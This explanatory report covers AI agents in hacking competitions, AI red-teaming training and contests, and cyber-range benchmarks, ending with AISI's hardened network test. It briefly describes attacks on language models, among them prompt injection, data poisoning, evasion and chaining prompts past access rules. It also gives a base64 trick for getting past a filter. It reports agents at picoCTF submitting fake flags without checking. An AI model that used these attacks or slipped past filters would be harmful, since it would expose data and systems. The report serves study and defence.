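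When Palisade Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5, a person operated the tools but the model did nearly all the reasoning. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how the researchers entered it in three competitions by pasting challenges into ChatGPT or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a solution failed, they showed ChatGPT the error message and it corrected the mistake. In the qualifier for ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest events, GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, finishing between teams ranked third and seventh in the world.

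GPT-5 solved a cryptography challenge called Empties, in which it had to recover a secret key from 19 signed messages and the source code of the signing program. The program hid the key by XORing it with random noise. Good noise would flip each bit half the time, but this noise did so only 42% of the time. The messages contained 760 noisy readings of every bit in the key, so a 1 would read as 1 about 441 times, while a 0 would read as 1 only about 319 times. GPT-5 worked out how to extract these readings and recovered the key in 35 minutes. The median human time was nearly six hours, measured from the challenge's release, although the fastest team took 25 minutes.

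RAND, an American research organisation, has compared people using chatbots with an agent on the same challenges. In its earlier study, people had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, even though some had a background in security, and access to AI made no statistically significant difference. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, then solved each of the challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with frozen programs.

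The models had improved between the two studies, and an agent can run commands while a chatbot mostly gives advice, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. In one case, a model also saved time by starting from what another model had already broken into. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only multiplies expertise, because the operators supplied almost none. The result applies to challenges like these, in which nobody is defending the target.

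Some useful supervision takes no hacking skill. At picoCTF in 2026, some agents found fake flags that people had posted online and submitted them without checking. Their owners learned of it when the organisers disqualified them. Kearns and colleagues treat these cases as preliminary evidence that people were using agents they couldn't supervise. A person who checked where the flags came from could have caught the mistake.

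### The argument over the future of competitions

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that Jeopardy-style competitions are now "a solved game" for good agents and measure only speed and computing power. In 2025 this was an exaggeration. Their own agent, CAI, missed four flags at NeuroGrid that the best human team found. At a competition on industrial control systems run by the security firm Dragos, CAI led after seven hours but finished sixth. They had stopped it halfway through, but by then it had gone more than three hours without solving anything. They admit that a small share of challenges is still hard to automate. They also work for Alias Robotics, which sells the model that CAI runs on.

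The claim was much closer to the truth by spring 2026, when the top 50 picoCTF teams had identical scores. In *The CTF scene is dead*, a player whose team regularly finished in the top ten of major competitions writes that after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a team could write a program that started a separate copy of Claude on every challenge, leave it running for an hour, and then work on whatever remained. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve some of Hack The Box's Insane-rated binary exploitation challenges from a single prompt. The player concludes that open online competitions have become "pay-to-win", because a team that can afford more agents finishes sooner.

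The essay's main concern is beginners. Competitions used to let them advance step by step and see their progress, but now they have to use AI to keep up before they have learned the skills it replaces. Some players compare language models to chess engines, which didn't destroy chess. The essay responds that chess players train with engines but may not use them during a match.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want attack-and-defence competitions to take over. Every team runs a copy of the same vulnerable service. Teams steal flags from one another's copies while repairing their own, and they lose points if their service stops working. Opponents keep changing the target, so an agent can't simply solve a fixed puzzle. OtterSec, which has put up $100,000 to fund new kinds of competition, doubts that the format is enough. It usually needs several people per team and rewards preparation and tricks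 with the scoring system. AI can also speed up some of the work that wins these contests, such as copying another team's attack.

OtterSec thinks the underlying problem is that a Jeopardy challenge is either solved or unsolved, so teams that solve everything look equally good. It prefers challenges that measure how well each solution performs. In June 2026, one of its staff ran a challenge based on a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server, then write cheats and bots to beat the other teams' players. OtterSec says the teams took different approaches and the ranking reflected their effort well. It doesn't yet know how to design this kind of challenge for cryptography, web hacking or binary exploitation.

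Other organisers have tried to keep the old format and limit AI. For its Holmes competition in September 2026, Hack The Box allowed AI as an aid but not "as a primary solver". An organiser of the RITSEC competition, sylvie, designed a few challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. Teams had to submit flags as soon as they found them, so the organisers could use very quick solves to decide whose work to examine. This catches careless users, but an agent could wait half an hour before submitting.

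Kearns and colleagues expect large online competitions to become mainly a way to learn. They expect serious comparison between players to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where people can watch one another work and agree on how much AI to allow.

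## Training people to attack AI, and testing AI agents

At events such as NeuroGrid, AI agents attack ordinary software, whereas in AI red teaming people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. For example, they might persuade a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order. Hack The Box trains people in AI red teaming. It also sells tests of how well AI agents attack and defend other systems, which is a separate business supported by different evidence.

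### The AI Red Teamer path

Hack The Box developed its AI Red Teamer path, a series of 12 Academy modules, with Google. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) names the subjects, which include these kinds of attack:

- Prompt injection: write text that makes a language model ignore its instructions.
- Output exploitation: make a model produce text that harms the program using it. If a website displays a chatbot's answers without checking them, an answer containing a script may run in the reader's browser.
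- Data poisoning: slip bad examples into the training data so that the model learns something false or acquires a hidden behaviour.
- Evasion: change an input slightly so that a model misjudges it.
- Privacy attacks: work out from a model's answers what was in its training data.

To see how evasion works, suppose a spam filter adds up a score for each word and blocks any message that reaches 4. A message with "free" (3 points) and "prize" (2 points) scores 5, so the filter blocks it. The attacker adds "meeting" and "regards", which each score −1 because they are common in legitimate mail. The total falls to 3, and the message gets through with its offer unchanged. Modern models use far more numbers, but an attacker who can read them can calculate which small change to the input changes the score most.

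The company says the path follows Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which covers the data, infrastructure, model and application that make up an AI system. Poisoning targets the data, evasion the model, and output exploitation the application. Hack The Box's announcements don't match modules to parts of the framework. The company is the sole source for its claim to be the only training provider aligned with SAIF.

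In December 2025, Hack The Box promised a certification for the first quarter of 2026, according to Ophie (2025), in *Hack The Box launches the world’s first AI cyber range*. The certification, called the HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert, launched on 2 April 2026. Candidates spend seven days attacking a simulated company's AI systems. To pass, they must also write a commercial-quality technical report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*.

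Some outside evidence suggests that the exam is in use. Billières, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), describes it in *Retex*. Synack, a security-testing company, now recognises the certificate and three others from Hack The Box, according to a company announcement in Training Industry. Neither source shows whether people who pass find more flaws in real AI systems.

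### The contest with HackerOne

In September 2025, Hack The Box ran a ten-day AI red-teaming competition with HackerOne, which manages programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The event, ai_gon3_rogu3, had 11 Jeopardy-style challenges. In nine, players had to extract protected data from a chatbot, and in the other two, make a model misjudge something, such as the urgency of a support ticket.

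*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025), a joint paper from the two companies, reports that 504 players registered and 217 solved at least one challenge. Of those 217 players, 213 (98%) solved the introductory challenge and 74 (34%) solved the last one.

The 98% is less informative than it looks, because the count of active players excludes anyone who tried the introductory challenge, failed and gave up. That exclusion almost guaranteed a figure close to 100%. The 34% is a share of all active players, including 47 who never opened the last challenge. Of the 170 who opened it, 44% solved it.

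The paper's figures imply that 123 players solved all ten challenges other than the last. All 123 then tried the last one, and 51 failed, which is a fairer measure of its difficulty.

In that challenge, Performance Crossroads, an assistant had access to private performance reviews and followed rules about which users could see them. Players had to chain several prompts to get past the rules. They often solved simpler challenges by changing the format of their text. If a filter blocks messages containing "password", a player can write the word in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The result, "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", is something the filter doesn't block but the model may be able to decode.

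b3rt0ll0 and z4nn (2025), in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, conclude that "layered defenses still win". But 74 players got through, and a company may need only one successful attacker to lose its data. The organisers also didn't run a version of Performance Crossroads with some of the layers removed, so the contest can't show how much the layers contributed. It does show that many players who could break simple defences couldn't break this one. For companies, b3rt0ll0 and z4nn recommend combining rules for the model with isolation of untrusted text and checks on the model's output.

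The paper also concludes that manipulating a model's judgement is easier than extracting data, since the average success rate was 82.5% for manipulation and 74.6% for data extraction. But only two challenges tested manipulation, and one data-extraction challenge, Performance Crossroads, accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the data-extraction average rises to about 80%.

When Hack The Box announced its certification, it cited the contest as evidence of demand. Only 43% of registrants had solved anything, which Ophie called a clear signal of a skills gap. Bozdemir and colleagues say this drop-off is common in CTFs. Active players typically captured their first flag 19 minutes after opening their first challenge. The median time from the start of the event was 13.6 hours because many players joined late.

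### HTB AI Range and its first benchmark

A cyber range is a simulated computer environment for practising or testing attack and defence. On 3 December 2025, Hack The Box launched HTB AI Range, a cyber range built for testing AI agents. According to *Benchmarking AI security* (b3rt0ll0, 2025), the company adds new targets every week, logs every action an agent takes, and lets customers use the logs to train their agents further. New targets are useful because a model may have seen published solutions to old ones during training. These details come from the company itself, which also claims that AI Range was the first of its kind.

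The launch announcement is unreliable on at least one point that outsiders can check, the results of AI vs. Humans. The best agents at that event missed only one challenge, which about 86% of the human teams also missed, but Ophie writes that people far outperformed AI on the final multi-step challenges. The announcement also dates the event to April instead of March.

AI Range's first benchmark is better documented. Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) describes the procedure:

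1. The company chose ten of its web challenges, covering the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most critical security risks in web applications.
2. For every attempt, it started a fresh copy of the target and gave the model the same prompt and the same harness.
3. The harness had three tools: a to-do list for planning, a command line for running attacks, and a checker that accepted or rejected flags.
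4. The model worked without human help for up to 100 turns.
5. An attempt succeeded only if the model submitted the correct flag. There was no partial credit.
6. Ten models each made ten attempts at each of the ten challenges, for a total of 1,000 runs.

The results fell steeply with difficulty.

| Difficulty | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Very Easy and Easy | Most models succeeded nearly every time |
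| Medium | All models did much worse; Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best |
| Hard | Gemini 3 Pro solved two challenges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one, once; the others solved none |

These results cover models available up to January 2026, when the company added four, including Claude Opus 4.5. None of the four appears by name in the written findings, so those findings may cover only the earlier models.

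The set-up caused some of the failures. Hack The Box says that agents often ran out of turns on Hard challenges or repeated the same steps, and that safety training made some models hesitate to attack. The company defends the turn limit, saying it simulates real operational limits, but a patient attacker could allow more turns.

Using one harness for every model makes the comparison fair, but it can understate what each model could do with better elicitation. The consulting firm Booz Allen found this when it tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished the attack at first, but a cheap harness then closed the gap.

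### Why a low average can hide a threat

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one Hard challenge in one of ten attempts. A success rate of 10% sounds harmless, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
With p = 0.1 and n = 10: 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65
```

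An agent with a true success rate of 10% has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries, and a 95% chance in 29 tries. It would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so a score of zero out of ten in the benchmark doesn't prove that a model can't solve a challenge.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a model fails because it doesn't know a technique, it may fail in the same way every time. An average across challenges can hide this, because a model that always solves one challenge and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but more attempts wouldn't help it. Failed attacks on a real company may also alert its staff, whereas failures in the benchmark had no consequences.

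Hack The Box's leaderboard takes repeated attempts into account. Hack The Box's *Build AI agents that are ready for real world cyber threats*, in an unofficial copy from March 2026, gives ten scores from 22.78% to 62.74%, without legible model names. The scores are averages of "pass@5", the chance of at least one success in five tries. The usual way to estimate this from ten attempts, of which c succeeded, is to ask how often a random five of them would include a success:

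```
pass@5 = 1 − C(10 − c, 5) / C(10, 5)
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model solves a challenge once in ten attempts, c is 1 and its score for that challenge is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. All ten published scores fit this formula for ten challenges with ten attempts each, so Hack The Box almost certainly used it. The top score of 62.74% therefore doesn't mean that the model succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

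Hack The Box was still presenting a ten-model benchmark with the same design in May 2026, according to the programme entry for its conference talk, *Can AI hack?* (2026). By then the models in the January update were several months old.

### What a network tests that a single challenge doesn't

In a single challenge, the agent can rely on the target having a flaw that produces a flag when exploited. On a network, it has to find the machines, break into one, steal passwords or other credentials there, and use them to reach the next. It may spend hours on a machine that gives no access to the rest of the network. It also has to keep track of what it has found and recover when a step fails.

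The risk of failure grows with each step an attack requires. If an attack needs ten successive steps and the agent has a 90% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An agent that can notice a failed step and try another route will do better, and a network range tests for that ability.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, includes both kinds of test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, but its average success rate on scenarios that required a complete attack was 59%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because one lucky attempt is enough to count a challenge as solved but barely raises an average. The older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on the same complete-attack scenarios.

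### The UK institute's hardest range

The strongest public evidence on how well AI agents attack networks comes from the British institute AISI. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, and its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one by December.

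Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The designers deliberately left no route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. Protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches each machine for attacks.

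Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the company's Windows systems. Its goal was to recover the administrator's password hash for the research systems. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
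| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably refer to the fastest run, since the median was three times as long. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are hard to attribute to luck, since a model that succeeded three quarters of the time would have only about a 3% chance of achieving them.

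The models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so members of the public might get refusals from the same models. No person or AI was responding to the attack, although automatic protection was running on the machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A router error also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they did not have to break into its outward-facing machines first. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

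Hack The Box's February 2026 benchmark article concluded that human experts "still vastly outperform AI" in long-term planning, creative attacks and higher-order reasoning, but AISI's result makes that untenable as a description of current AI. The evidence was thin even in February, because none of the benchmark's 1,000 runs involved a person. At NeuroGrid, three months before the article, the best human team had beaten the best AI team by only 36 challenges to 32. By December, a model could plan and carry out a 15-hour attack, inventing techniques as it went, on a network that professionals had designed to keep attackers out. AISI's result shows that current models can do this kind of work, but not that they are better than the best people, because AISI tested three models and no human experts.

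### Scoring agents and their supervisors

Companies that use such agents need to know how well the agents perform and whether staff can catch the agents' mistakes. Hack The Box offers to measure both in the Enterprise Edition of AI Range. A customer connects an agent and assigns it a job, and AI Range records how the agent does without help. Lagonsin reports that the customer gets a score for the role, a pass or fail for each environment, and a record over time. Repeating the test can show whether a new model or a software update has made the agent worse.

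A separate score measures whether the people in charge can review an agent's work, recognise errors and weak reasoning, and decide when to step in. The first two roles are penetration tester and security operations analyst. In the analyst scenarios, people use AI to review alerts and investigate suspicious activity, and must judge the actions it recommends.

This comes closer than the competitions to measuring what supervision adds, but the launch announcement includes no results. A useful score would have to penalise false alarms as well as missed errors, because a supervisor who rejected every action an agent took would never miss an error.

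Hack The Box says AI labs, governments and large cloud companies have used AI Range, but it doesn't name them. Its customer counts are hard to reconcile. It claimed 1,500 enterprise and government customers when it launched AI Range in December 2025, and more than 800 enterprise customers in October 2026. Government customers might account for some of the difference.

On 10 November 2026, RemoteThreat, which describes itself as a platform for offensive cyber operations, announced a partnership with Hack The Box (RemoteThreat, 2026). The stated aim is to evaluate more realistically how people and AI work together in such operations.
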